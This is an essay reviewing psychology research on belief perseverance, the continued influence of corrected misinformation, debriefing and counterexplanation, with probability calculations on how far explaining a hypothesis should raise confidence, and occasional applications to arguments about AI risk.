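A much larger body of research studies the continued influence effect, in which information keeps shaping people's inferences after they have read a correction, even though they remember the correction. In the best-known experiment, from *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994), participants read messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. When asked afterwards about details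 such as the explosions and thick smoke, many participants still answered as though the paint and gas had been there. They did this much less when the correction came with evidence of another cause, such as arson.

Explanation plays a different part here than in belief perseverance. In the firefighter study, the researchers withdrew the evidence and the explanation remained. In the warehouse study, the researchers withdrew the explanation for a fire, so readers still knew about the fire but could no longer account for it.

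The leading theory centers on that gap. It holds that readers build a mental picture of what happened and why, and that a correction often fails to change the whole picture. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a 2025 review, says that people prefer a complete but incorrect account to an incomplete one, and recommends that corrections supply a replacement cause. It also warns that coming up with causal explanations for a false claim may entrench it, which is close to what Davies found.

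*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) tested the theory more directly than earlier studies had. The researchers gave 435 people a news report in which a city shuts down its waterworks after dead fish appear in the water. The report blamed a company for dumping toxic chemicals and later said that there was no evidence against it. The researchers asked participants how they understood the situation, once after the accusation and once after the retraction. The retraction reduced agreement with the accusation on all nine questions. But the more a participant's understanding still featured the company after the retraction, the more they tended to blame it at the end, with a correlation of 0.57 (1 would be a perfect match).

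The accusation and the retraction each came from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. When participants knew the source before reading a statement, they believed the journalist's accusation more, and a journalist's retraction did more to undo the accusation. When they learned the source only afterwards, it made no difference to their final judgements. So people who had already built a picture of events didn't revise it on learning that the accuser was a blogger. Hey and colleagues take this as strong support for the theory.

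The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the questions about people's understanding and the final statements both measure how far they agreed with the accusation. A person who blames the company halfway through will probably still blame it at the end, however memory works. The result about timing is better evidence, since the researchers chose at random who learned about the sources early. But the theory didn't predict that a credible retraction would reduce the final blame by more than the change in people's understanding could account for.

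Two careful meta-analyses disagree widely about the size of the continued influence effect. *Debunking* (Chan and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 estimates from experiments with 6,878 participants. After a correction, people who had seen the misinformation still differed from people who had not by between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations. Before any correction, misinformation shifted beliefs by between 2.41 and 3.08 standard deviations, so very roughly a third of its effect survived. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found an average correlation of 0.05 in size. That corresponds to about a tenth of a standard deviation and only just reached statistical significance. The two estimates differ by a factor of seven or more, so the result must depend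 heavily on which experiments are included, and neither figure is safe to quote as *the* size of the effect.

Chan and colleagues also found that misinformation persisted more when people had generated reasons in support of it. This result agrees with Davies and with the firefighter study, and draws on many more participants than either. But it comes from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways, so it can't establish by itself that generating reasons was the cause.

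Corrections usually weaken belief in a false claim, even when they don't eliminate it. *Misinformation and Its Correction* (2012), a review, warned that retractions can backfire and strengthen the belief. One suggested cause was that a correction has to repeat the claim, which makes it more familiar. But *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* reports that later studies have failed to reproduce a backfire from familiarity.

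### Debriefings that work

Recent studies of debriefing are more encouraging than those from the 1970s. In *Unringing the bell*, researchers led 52% of participants to believe in an event that never happened to them. Just under 7% still believed in it right after the debriefing, as did 8% of the 101 people who answered again three days later. In *Debriefing works*, people read fake news stories and then received a detailed debriefing. A week later, they found the debunked stories less believable than fake stories they had never seen before.

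In both studies, memories persisted more than beliefs did. Some people knew that an event hadn't happened but still seemed to remember it, which psychologists call a nonbelieved memory. *What happens after debriefing?* (Greenspan and Loftus, 2021) cites a participant in an earlier study who accepted that a childhood balloon ride never happened but still had images of the balloon.

How well a debriefing works depends heavily on what it contains. Greenspan and Loftus showed people a short video of a theft and then misled them with questions that mentioned false details, such as a red jacket when the jacket was grey. After a typical debriefing, some participants still endorsed the false details a week later. After a fuller one that named and described each false detail, the effect of the misleading questions disappeared. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*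 reports that standard debriefings are especially likely to fail for partisan claims, and that beliefs returned to their baseline when participants read a thorough correction and then had to affirm that the claim was false. The paper also raises the question of whether those participants sincerely changed their minds. The doubt is reasonable, because they had to affirm that the claim was false before they could finish.

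These debriefings succeeded, while the one in the firefighter study left much of the belief in place. Better wording may be part of the reason, but the debriefings also differed in what they denied. A person who learns that a news story is fake, or that a balloon ride never happened, learns that the belief itself is false. The firefighter students learned only that two case histories were invented. Nobody told them that boldness doesn't help firefighters, and the researchers said they didn't know whether it does. Similarly, the warning about the deepfake didn't clear John Carter. Perseverance seems to be strongest when a correction removes the support for a conclusion but leaves the conclusion open, though no experiment described here compares the two kinds of correction directly.

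If that is right, the older experiments are the better guide to arguments about AI, because finding a flaw in such an argument removes a reason to believe its conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. This applies both to accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe and to arguments that a system is safe.

(Feelings may outlast a debriefing even when it is clear. Miketta (2018), in *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions*, found that people who had received insulting false feedback reported lower well-being for a day or longer after learning that it was false. That is a different outcome from believing a hypothesis, but it suggests that a frightening or comforting idea could leave a mood behind as well as a belief.)

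### When keeping the belief is reasonable

Psychologists also use "belief perseverance" to mean refusing to change one's mind when new evidence points the other way. The evidence that people do this has its own problems. According to *conflicting evidence*, a Hobart and William Smith Colleges news item about the psychologist Stephanie Anglin, people in Anglin's research did shift their beliefs in response to scientific evidence. Anglin was surprised enough to check for an error in how the data were coded. The experiments described above withdraw the old evidence and present no new evidence against the belief, so their results don't imply that people are closed-minded in general.

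Anderson and colleagues think perseverance is sometimes justified. Besides allowing exceptions for invented cases that remind people of real ones, they argue that a belief supported by several independent sources *should* survive an attack on one of them. It may even be more rational to distrust the attack. A doctor who has seen a treatment work in a dozen good trials shouldn't abandon it because one of them turns out to be fraudulent, and someone who changed their mind at every challenge would do worse than someone who kept theories that had served them well. This argument doesn't justify the firefighter students' perseverance, since their new belief rested on two cases.

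In practice it is hard to tell which position one is in. A student who has explained why boldness helps firefighters might recall a brave firefighter from the news and count him as independent support. A student who has explained why caution helps might instead recall one who died because he rushed in. Both examples are real evidence, but each student found theirs because of a randomly assigned task. Anderson and colleagues suggested asking people, after the debriefing, to explain the opposite relationship as well, which would lead both students to look for the evidence they had missed.

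## Experiments in which people explain more than one outcome

Craig Anderson tested that suggestion on the firefighter task in *Inoculation and counterexplanation debiasing techniques in the perseverance of social theories* (1982). After learning that the cases were fictitious, some participants wrote an explanation for the opposite of the relationship they had first explained. This technique, called counterexplanation, significantly reduced the influence of the first explanation, but people still leaned towards the relationship they had explained first.

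Anderson also had some participants explain why boldness might help firefighters, and why caution might, before they saw any cases. This "inoculation" worked about as well as counterexplanation. Litchfield and Fan (2007), in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, add that it made more than one explanation seem plausible while people were still forming a view. The drawback is that people would have to do it before reading about any subject, even when what they read turns out to be true. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, left inoculation out of their experiment because it takes so much effort.

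*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, with 150 participants, in which prompts to consider the opposite reduced bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Someone considering the opposite might ask whether a study would have convinced them if its results had gone the other way. One experiment examined how people judge new evidence about social issues, and the other examined how they test their impressions of someone's personality.

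That result also counts against the idea that participants were just trying to please the researchers. Telling people to be unbiased makes it clear what the researchers want, yet it helped less. Motivation may still matter when people have more at stake. Hirt and Markman describe a 1995 experiment by Schuette and Fazio in which participants expected the researchers to compare their judgements with an expert panel's, and expected to have to justify them to other participants. They showed no bias when judging new evidence.

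### Why a second explanation helps

Anderson's results don't show why counterexplanation works. When there are only two possibilities, someone who has explained both could end up near the middle of the scale for several reasons. They might average the two explanations. They might be confused, and choose the middle because it commits them to nothing. Or they might realise that the matter is less predictable than they had thought, and start considering other possibilities on their own.

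Hirt and Markman separated these accounts by adding a third possibility, that risk-taking makes no difference to how well firefighters do. They gave 307 students a version of the firefighter cases in which each man had given two risky answers and two cautious ones, so the cases showed no relationship. Some students then explained one relationship (positive, negative or none), and others explained two, in either order. A control group did maths problems instead. The experimenters did not withdraw the cases afterwards, so the experiment concerns the explanation effect, not belief perseverance.

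Finally, the students estimated the correlation between risk-taking and success among firefighters, on a scale from −1 to 1. The control group's average was 0.32. Students who had explained only a positive relationship averaged 0.65, and those who had explained only a negative one averaged −0.17. Among students who had explained two relationships, the group averages ranged from 0.26 to 0.33, regardless of which two they had explained or in what order.

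The table compares those averages with each account's predictions. The predictions for splitting the difference are the midpoints between the averages of the students who explained only one relationship.

| Relationships explained | Splitting the difference | Confusion | Considering other possibilities | Actual averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and none | 0.47 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.26 and 0.27 |
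| Positive and negative | 0.24 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.33 and 0.33 |
| Negative and none | 0.06 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.30 and 0.30 |

If the students had split the difference, those in the top row would have given estimates 0.41 higher than those in the bottom row. Each row represents about 50 students, and the researchers had easily detected a gap of 0.36 between smaller groups, so they would very probably have noticed this one.

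Confusion is also a poor explanation for the results. The estimates were reliably above zero, and students who had explained two relationships were as confident in their estimates as everyone else. They also hedged their written reasons about as often as students who had explained one relationship (27% versus 23%).

The written reasons also support the third account. When students justified their estimates, those who had explained two relationships mentioned an average of 1.58 possible relationships, close to the control group's 1.55, while those who had explained only one mentioned 1.29. Students who had explained two were also as likely to mention a relationship they had not explained as one they had. A 2024 review, *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, still lists splitting the difference and uncertainty as possible mechanisms. They may well operate in other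 settings, but they fit the results of this experiment poorly.

Students who explained only why there might be *no* relationship gave estimates averaging 0.29, almost the same as the control group. This is puzzling, because their estimates should have moved towards zero if explaining a hypothesis always raised confidence in it. Perhaps it is hard to tell a causal story about something that makes no difference. Reassuring accounts of AI may still raise confidence, although they too explain why something won't happen. A safety mechanism is usually a process that prevents harm, which gives people a causal story to tell.

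### The alternative has to be plausible

In a second experiment, Hirt and Markman tested whether the second explanation has to favour a different side. They gave 548 students information about two fictional school football teams that were about to play each other. Some students explained both a narrow win and a convincing win for the same team, in either order. Facts favouring that team made up a larger share of what these students remembered than of what the control group remembered, but the two groups' predictions did not differ. Hirt and Markman conclude that considering any other version of events is enough to remove the influence of the first.

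That is hard to accept as a general rule, because it would mean that someone who explained how AI could cause a moderate disaster, and then how it could cause an extreme one, would be no more worried than someone who had explained neither.

Both experiments also have a flaw. Before the second explanation, students doing the firefighter task read, "Obviously, this is not the only possible relationship between these two variables." Students in the football experiment read a reminder that nobody yet knew the result. Students who explained only one outcome read neither reminder, so the reminders may have caused some of the benefit that Hirt and Markman credit to the explaining.

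Their third experiment largely avoids this problem. In May and June 1993, they recruited 115 baseball followers and gave them scouting reports on the seven teams in one division of the major leagues. Everyone outside the control group read that nobody yet knew who would win, then explained why the Montreal Expos might finish first. Most of them then explained why another team might finish first. One of the seven teams, the Florida Marlins, was in its first season. New teams nearly always do badly, and the control group expected the Marlins to come last or close to it.

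| What participants explained | Average chance given to the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 46% |
| Expos only | 69% |
| Expos, then St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos, then Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then another team of their own choice | 45% |
| Expos, then Florida Marlins | 64% |

Explaining a win by the Cardinals, the Cubs or a team of their choice brought people's estimates back to about the control group's level, but explaining a Marlins win did not. The Marlins group also wrote a second explanation, so the extra writing can't have caused the change in the other groups. A wish to please the researchers is also an unlikely cause, because participants could have guessed just as easily from the Marlins task that the researchers wanted a lower estimate.

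People who explained a win by a plausible alternative, the Cardinals or the Cubs, did not predict a significantly higher rank for that team than the control group did. But they ranked the Philadelphia Phillies, who were leading the division at the time, at about 2nd, though they had not been asked to explain a Phillies win. People who had explained only the Expos put the Phillies at about 3rd. So explaining a Cardinals win seems to have reminded people of the Expos' most serious rival, as the third account predicts.

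Each group had only about 19 people, but the main difference is large, and Litchfield and Fan cite a 2004 study by Hirt, Kardes and Markman that found the plausibility effect again. They also cite work on legal arguments in which a weak argument for the other side did not lower people's confidence in a strong case, and sometimes raised it.

If a Marlins win really is far-fetched, it is reasonable that thinking about one doesn't make people doubt the Expos. But how plausible an outcome seems depends on who is explaining it. Among people who explained why a second team might win, those who thought that team less likely to win gave the Expos a higher chance. Counterexplanation may therefore lower confidence least in the people who are surest of their view. Someone convinced that AI will end in catastrophe may find a safe outcome as far-fetched as these fans found a Marlins win, and someone convinced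 that the safeguards will hold may think the same of a catastrophe.

Explaining had somewhat less effect on people who knew more about the sport. Among people who explained only the Expos, those who knew more about baseball gave the Expos a lower chance, and in the football experiment, students who knew more about football were less affected by explaining.

### Two explanations at once, or one after the other

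In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the list of possible outcomes. Outside the laboratory, people often have to work out the possibilities themselves. Litchfield and Fan studied this by giving participants a short case about a manager at a hamburger chain who complains that all her employees steal food, and asking them what they thought was going on.

Some participants wrote one explanation. Others wrote one, then had to imagine that it was wrong and write another, which Litchfield and Fan call sequential explanation. A third group set out to write two explanations that could both be good. This approach, simultaneous explanation, comes from scenario planning, in which managers develop several pictures of the future without favouring any of them.

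In both experiments, one with 204 psychology students and one with 219 business students, people who wrote two explanations were less willing to act before getting more information. Writing a second explanation did not make their first one worse. A few people who were asked for only one explanation volunteered a second, but these were less detailed than the second explanations the researchers had requested.

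But writing two explanations didn't reliably make people more curious. In the experiment with psychology students, it led them to ask about a wider range of things. The business students, who had a longer version of the case with accounts and a floor plan, showed no overall increase in the number or range of their questions. Litchfield and Fan suggest that a detailed second explanation gives people more to ask about, but that having two good explanations can also make them feel they already know enough.

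Simultaneous explanation made people more confident in their second explanation than sequential explanation did. That could be because the instructions for sequential explanation told people to imagine that their first answer was wrong, which might have made the next one feel like a fallback. Neither method reduced confidence in the first explanation. In the baseball experiment, by contrast, explaining a plausible rival reduced people's confidence in their predictions about the Expos. Litchfield and Fan didn't measure whether anyone's diagnosis was right, and they say their results don't show that writing two explanations leads to better judgements.

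### Talking it over

Discussion might have the same effect as counterexplanation, since other people tend to raise possibilities that one person has missed. Wright, Johnson and colleagues tested this in *The impact of group discussion on the theory-perseverance bias* (1996), using the firefighter task with Canadian undergraduates. After learning that the cases were fictitious, some students gave their opinions immediately. Others first discussed the question in a group for seven minutes, read a transcript of such a discussion, or thought about the question alone for seven minutes.

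Only the students who answered immediately gave biased judgements. Discussion helped, but so did thinking quietly for the same length of time. In two further studies, Wright and colleagues found that discussion works because people hear persuasive arguments, not because they compare their opinions with everyone else's. If so, a group whose members all know the same arguments would probably gain little from discussion.

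This is hard to reconcile with Anderson's 1983 experiment, in which discredited beliefs lasted a week. If seven minutes of thought is enough to remove the bias, those beliefs should have faded well before then. Perhaps people rarely think about such a question for seven minutes unless somebody makes them. Or perhaps some bias remained after seven minutes, but Wright and colleagues' studies were too small to detect it.

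### When looking for alternatives backfires

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found that asking people for ten alternatives works less well than asking for two. Students read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Most were told who had won (some that it was the British, others that it was the Gurkhas), and some of these then listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won. In the second of two experiments, which had 79 students, they all estimated how likely the winner's victory would have seemed beforehand.

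Students who didn't know the result of the war gave a side an average 48% chance of winning. Knowing that it had won raised this to 58%, which is ordinary hindsight bias. Students who listed two ways the war could have gone differently said 54%, while those asked to list ten said 68%. This last group was the most confident in the result, even though they had listed nearly nine alternatives on average, far more than anyone else.

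Sanna and colleagues attribute this to how hard the task felt. People find it hard to think of ten alternatives and seem to conclude that there can't be many. The students who had to list ten rated the task as harder, and the harder a student found it, the more likely they thought the actual result had been.

*Debiasing the hindsight bias* also supports this account. Participants listed 4 or 12 ways a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing 12 increased hindsight bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty of the task to their own lack of knowledge. Conversely, in *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, people who listed many reasons for the actual outcome thought that outcome less likely than people who listed few. *Belief perseverance the role of accessible content and accessibility experiences* (2010)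 extends the idea from hindsight to belief perseverance.

The groups in the 2002 experiments had about 20 students each, and the same few psychologists produced most of this evidence. Listing two alternatives didn't significantly reduce hindsight bias (54% against 58%), so the experiment shows that listing many alternatives can backfire, but not that listing a few helps. Still, a person who wants to test a belief should look for one or two good alternatives, which takes little effort, and shouldn't treat difficulty finding a tenth as evidence that the belief is true. The same caution applies to anyone who asks a worried person for ten ways AI could turn out well, or a confident engineer for ten ways a safeguard could fail.

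### Recent tests

No one seems to have published a large preregistered replication of Hirt and Markman's experiments. The best recent evidence on counterexplanation comes from Siebert and Siebert's 2023 experiment with 251 participants. They measured participants' opinions before and after they read false information, after its retraction, and after an exercise meant to undo any remaining influence. This let them compare participants' final opinions with their original ones as well as with a control group's.

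Counterexplanation had a medium-sized effect, as did awareness training, in which people read about belief perseverance and how it can mislead them. Reading ready-made arguments for the opposite claim had a very large effect and took less effort than writing an explanation.

This need not conflict with Davies, who found that explanations people write preserve a discredited belief better than explanations they read, because Davies studied explanations for the belief and these arguments were against it. People who have to invent the opposing case may come up with a poor one, while readers are given a good one. Ready-made arguments can also contain new evidence, so they may change opinions through ordinary persuasion without reducing the effect of the earlier explanation.

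This was certainly possible in the follow-up, *Enhancing misinformation correction* (2024), where the opposing arguments came from real research and linked to it. Siebert and Siebert showed 876 young British adults a made-up article claiming that companies do better when their employees work from home, and then retracted it. Only 364, about 42%, showed belief perseverance by the researchers' measure. Among those people, awareness training and ready-made arguments each reduced it, and the combination reduced it more than either alone. The paper also describes both methods as more effective than counterexplanation, but it didn't test counterexplanation again, and in the 2023 results awareness training and counterexplanation were nearly equally effective.

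### Back to the control group's answer

When counterexplanation succeeds completely, people give the answer they would have given without explaining anything, which may be wrong. On the firefighter task, the control group estimated a correlation of 0.32 even though the cases showed a correlation of zero, presumably because most people already think boldness helps. But two men's answers to a test are poor evidence about firefighters in general, so 0.32 could be closer to the truth than zero. Because the true figure is unknown, the experiment can't show whether the second explanation made the students more accurate.

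The baseball followers' estimates were probably too high even without any explaining. The control group gave the Expos a 46% chance but on average ranked the Phillies, who did win, slightly above them. If they thought the Phillies were at least as likely to win, that left no more than 8% for the other five teams, four of which they considered fairly strong. A second explanation lowered people's estimates from 69% to about 46%, which was very likely an improvement, but it didn't correct any error in their starting estimate. A second explanation could also do harm if the first had brought a good reason to mind and moved a person closer to the truth, because returning them to their starting estimate would undo that gain.

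Hirt and Markman cite studies from 1980 and 1985 in which considering the opposite reduced overconfidence. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 on claims that were known to be true or false. Some heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides of a claim, and others heard one adviser argue one side. Those who heard both sides judged the claims more accurately, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. When a single adviser argued for what people already believed, their accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 61.3%. Participants heard arguments but didn't have to write any, so those who heard both sides may have done better because they learned more about each claim, and not because a second explanation weakened the effect of the first.

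## Why explaining raises confidence, and when it should

Explaining a plausible alternative can undo the effect of explaining the original hypothesis, but this doesn't show why the original explanation raised confidence or whether it should have. Psychologists have proposed three main accounts of why explaining a hypothesis raises confidence in it.

According to the argument-availability account, people judge a claim by the arguments that come to mind. A student who has just explained why boldness helps firefighters can easily recall arguments for boldness and has thought of few for caution. When asked what makes a good firefighter, the student therefore relies on the arguments for boldness.

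Anderson, New and Speer (1985), in *Argument Availability as a Mediator of Social Theory Perseverance*, tested this account. Participants read the firefighter cases, half of them learned that the cases were fictitious, and everyone reported their beliefs. Afterward, they wrote explanations for both relationships so that the researchers could measure how available the arguments on each side were. The arguments tended to favor the same relationship as the surviving beliefs. Within each group, people with more arguments available for a relationship also tended to believe in it more. But some of the perseverance remained after the researchers adjusted for argument availability.

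Because participants reported their beliefs before writing any arguments, the beliefs may have produced the arguments. Someone who already thinks boldness helps will probably write a better case for it. The perseverance that remained could mean that something besides arguments contributed to it, or only that the researchers measured argument availability imperfectly.

A second account is that people judge an event likely if they can easily imagine how it might come about. Hirt and Markman call this the simulation heuristic. People who have many arguments usually found them easily, but not always. If people judged by how many arguments they had, the students who had to list ten ways a war could have ended differently should have been the least confident in the actual result, but they were the most confident.

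The third account comes from Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*. When people temporarily assume a hypothesis is true, they picture the problem differently, weigh the evidence differently and look for different things. Suppose someone reading the psychiatric patient's history assumes that he later joined the Peace Corps. The reader now asks what led him to join instead of whether he would. A lonely childhood could point either way, but the reader takes it as a reason to seek company abroad. The reader also looks for signs of generosity rather than signs that he hates travelling.

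Koehler's account predicts that any task in which people treat a hypothesis as true should raise their confidence in it, whether or not they write an explanation.

### How well each account fits the experiments

Carroll found that explaining an election result raised confidence no more than imagining it did, as Koehler would expect, though the study was too small to be strong evidence. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) go further and propose that people overestimate an outcome's likelihood when a question merely states it. One of their examples is the question of how likely the price of oil is to exceed $85 a barrel if Iran stops supplying it. The question puts one outcome in readers' minds without requiring them to explain or imagine anything. If they are right, control groups in explanation experiments also give inflated estimates, because researchers have to name an event to ask about it.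 The measured effect of explaining would then be smaller than the full effect of concentrating on one possibility.

In *Option fixation* (2007), Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt provide better evidence, using general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether Shakespeare was born in Stratford or London. They propose that people tentatively assume the answer that feels more familiar is true, search their memory for facts that would explain why, and base their confidence on how good the explanation seems. The other answer gets little attention. In two experiments, some participants chose an answer and then judged each answer separately, as if they had seen no other. This made them less confident than participants who followed the usual procedure of judging only the answer they chose.

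It also reduced their *overconfidence*, which the researchers could measure because they knew the right answers. However, the researchers varied which answers people judged and didn't directly vary whether people explained them, so the experiments didn't isolate the effect of explaining, which is part of the researchers' theory.

(They also report that later researchers have had trouble repeating the 1980 result, cited by Hirt and Markman, on reducing overconfidence.)

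*Taking Into Account the Strength of an Alternative Hypothesis* (McenzieKenzie, 1998) supports the part of Koehler's account about how people picture the problem. Participants learned about two illnesses in one of two ways. One way led them to consider both illnesses when they requested information, made a diagnosis and said how confident they were, while the other led them to neglect the alternative. So how much people consider an alternative depends partly on how they came to think about the problem, not only on what they know.

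Two results count against Koehler's prediction that treating a hypothesis as true is enough to raise confidence in it. Students who tried to imagine catching a disease with hard-to-picture symptoms thought they were *less* likely to catch it, and students who explained why risk-taking makes no difference to firefighters hardly changed their estimates. Koehler could reply that people who assume a hypothesis still check it against what they know, and sometimes find a poor fit. That is reasonable, but it means that treating a hypothesis as true isn't always enough to raise confidence. The ease account explains the disease result without this adjustment.

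Davies's experiments, however, are easier to explain with Koehler's account. People who had written an explanation later thought of fewer reasons against the outcome than people who had read one. Argument availability describes this result but doesn't explain why writing and reading would have different effects. Davies didn't test this, but perhaps a writer has to keep assuming the outcome is true while writing, whereas a reader can stop at any sentence and object.

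The accounts may describe different stages of one process, in which someone assumes a hypothesis is true, searches for support, and ends up with arguments that come easily to mind. Hirt and Markman point out that in both Koehler's account and the argument-availability account, explaining makes supporting information more accessible, and people then don't allow for the reason it is accessible. Because of this overlap, few experiments can distinguish between the two accounts.

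### What a person can learn by explaining

The added confidence may still be justified. Lombrozo notes that research on learning has mostly considered new evidence from observation and from what other people tell us. But people also learn by thinking, including by explaining. A homeowner may know that water expands when it freezes, and that the attic pipes are full of water and uninsulated, without ever having connected these facts. When the homeowner works out how a cold night could burst a pipe, a burst pipe should seem more likely than before, although nothing in the attic has changed.

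Finding a good explanation for a hypothesis is also evidence that it is true, if good explanations are easier to find for true hypotheses than for false ones. The evidence is stronger when the person didn't expect to find one. Someone who thinks a rumour is absurd and then sees exactly how it could be true has more reason to reconsider than someone who could have told a good story about any rumour.

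When an explanation comes from someone else, that person is another source of information. Tešić and Hahn studied this with everyday claims, such as the claim that quarantines ended the Black Death. In their first experiment, people who read only the claims were on average 59% confident in them, while people who also read an explanation were on average 70% confident.

In the second experiment, characters made the claims in conversation. Dave, for example, made the claim about the Black Death. When the speakers also explained their claims, participants' confidence in the claims rose from 51% to 62%, and their ratings of the speakers' reliability rose from 45% to 58%. The change in rated reliability statistically accounted for about 90% of the change in confidence. But that figure came from only 52 people, who rated both, and the causation could run the other way, since someone convinced by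 Dave's explanation might well decide that he is reliable.

In their last and largest experiment, Tešić and Hahn therefore varied the speakers' expertise. They randomly assigned 959 people to read claims from experts or non-experts, with or without an explanation. In the Black Death conversation, for instance, Dave was either a senior researcher or a high school student.

| Speakers | Confidence without an explanation | Confidence with an explanation | Increase |
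|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 49.0% | 60.3% | 11.3 points |
| Experts | 64.8% | 70.0% | 5.2 points |

Explanations added less when listeners already knew that the speaker knew the subject, as we would expect if explanations work partly by showing this. It is sensible to treat a stranger's explanation as evidence of expertise if people who know a subject can explain their claims more often than people who don't. That is a poor assumption where plausible explanations are easy to make up. Listeners can also mistake other things for expertise. Tešić and Hahn suggest that this is one reason why non-experts in earlier research found bad explanations more satisfying when they included irrelevant neuroscience.

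Part of the increase may have had nothing to do with explaining. Dave's explanation included the factual claim that uninfected people in the 14th century mostly stayed at home. A listener who believes this has learned some evidence for the role of quarantines. The researchers also used only explanations that earlier participants had rated as good, and they expect that a poor one might lower confidence.

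Someone who writes their own explanation has no speaker to learn about, so Tešić and Hahn's findings can't justify the higher estimates in the Peace Corps experiment. They may justify some of the confidence people gain from listening to an expert on AI, whether the expert is alarming or reassuring.

### What a coherent person expects beforehand

Explaining can teach people something, then. Without more information, probability theory can't determine how much their confidence should change, but it does limit the *average* change.

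Take a hypothesis H and a person who is about to try to explain why it might be true. The attempt will either succeed, meaning that it produces a good explanation, or fail. If H is true, it is true together with a success or together with a failure, and never both. So

$$P(H) = P(H \text{ and success}) + P(H \text{ and failure}).$$

The probability that two things both hold is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. This gives

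$$P(H) = P(\text{success})\,P(H \mid \text{success}) + P(\text{failure})\,P(H \mid \text{failure}).$$

The right-hand side is the average of the two probabilities the person could end up with, each weighted by the chance of ending up with it. This average is the person's expected later probability, and it equals the present one. Coherent people can expect to change their minds, but they can't expect to become more confident on average, because then they should already be more confident now.

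Suppose the person starts by giving H a 20% chance. They think they would find a good explanation 90% of the time if H were true, and 60% of the time if it were false. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.66,$$

$$P(H \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.18}{0.66} \approx 0.27, \qquad P(H \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.02}{0.34} \approx 0.06.$$

A success should raise their confidence by about 7 points, and a failure should lower it by about 14. The fall is twice as large because failure is about half as likely as success, so the expected change is zero.

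The size of the change depends on how easily the person could have explained a false hypothesis. In each row of the table, the person starts at 20%.

| Chance of a good explanation if H is true | Chance if H is false | Confidence after success | Confidence after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 20.3% | 7.7% |
| 90% | 60% | 27.3% | 5.9% |
| 30% | 5% | 60.0% | 15.6% |

In the top row, the person could explain almost anything, so succeeding means almost nothing. In the bottom row, a good explanation would be a surprise, and finding one should triple their confidence. (Real explanations aren't simply good or absent. With more grades of quality, the person averages over more outcomes, and the expected later probability still equals the present one.)

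This makes a large rise in confidence after a writing exercise hard to defend. To go from 10% to 20% because they found a good explanation, a person has to think they were at least 2.25 times as likely to find one if the hypothesis was true as if it was false. They would therefore have to fail to find a good explanation for a false hypothesis at least 56% of the time. Most people asked why a patient might join the Peace Corps can probably think of a reason, and they could probably have thought of one if asked why he might join the navy instead.

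One objection is that the equation applies to people who learn new facts, and an explainer may learn none. Standard probability theory even assumes that people already see everything that follows from what they know, so they would have nothing to learn by thinking. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes an idealised reasoner that has to work out logical consequences over time, and proves a similar result for it, "No Expected Net Update". Roughly, as time goes on, the reasoner's current probabilities come to match the ones it expects to have after thinking for longer. The result is about a mathematical ideal, not people, but it suggests that learning by thinking doesn't justify expecting to become more confident.

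### Adding up the answers of two groups

A rise in one group's average confidence still doesn't prove that anybody made a mistake. If the hypothesis is true, people who look for good explanations may find them more often than they expected, and become more confident for good reasons. A better test uses two groups.

Researchers randomly assign people to explain either H or not-H, then ask each person for the probability of the outcome they explained. The two groups start with the same beliefs apart from chance differences, so if people initially give H a 10% probability on average, they give not-H 90%. Coherent people don't expect explaining an outcome to change their probability for it on average. The two groups' average answers should therefore add up to about 100%.

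Suppose that H is an AI catastrophe. The people who explain how it could happen go from 10% to 20%, and the people who explain why safeguards will prevent it go from 90% to 95%. The sum is

$$0.20 + 0.95 = 1.15.$$

If the people who gave "no catastrophe" 95% would give catastrophe 5%, the extra 0.15 is the gap between the two groups' estimates of a catastrophe, 20% and 5%. So the sum exceeds 1 whenever each group thinks the outcome it explained is more likely than the other group does. This was true of the students who imagined a Carter victory and those who imagined a Ford victory. The test also works with more than two outcomes. The baseball followers who explained only a win for the Expos gave them a 69% chance, so if another group had explained only a win for the Phillies and given them more than 31%, the sum would have been above 1.

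When the sum is too high, people have failed to allow for having looked for reasons on only one side. Everyone in the example had the same information about AI, and chance decided which half of the question they explored. Each person could have reasoned, "I went looking for reasons on one side, and I would probably have found some even if that side were wrong." Suppose a buyer asks an estate agent for the good points of a house and hears about its south-facing garden. The garden is real and worth knowing about, but the agent would have found something nice to mention about almost any house, so a sensible buyer becomes only slightly keener. A buyer who becomes much keener has forgotten that they asked only for good points.

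A sum well above 1 means people didn't allow enough for this. They may have become too confident when they found an explanation, or not doubtful enough when they couldn't find one. They may have counted a weak explanation as a good one. Or they may have been coherent but wrong about how easily they could explain something false.

The group averages don't show who made the mistake. Everyone may have overreacted a little, or a few people may have overreacted a lot, and one whole group may even be right. As in the firefighter study, any one person may have found a real reason and changed their confidence by the right amount.

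Researchers who use the test must keep people who couldn't write a good explanation in the sample, because those are the people whose confidence should have fallen. They should also question two groups who explained nothing, one about H and the other about not-H, in case naming an outcome is enough to push the sum above 1, as Koriat and colleagues' proposal implies.

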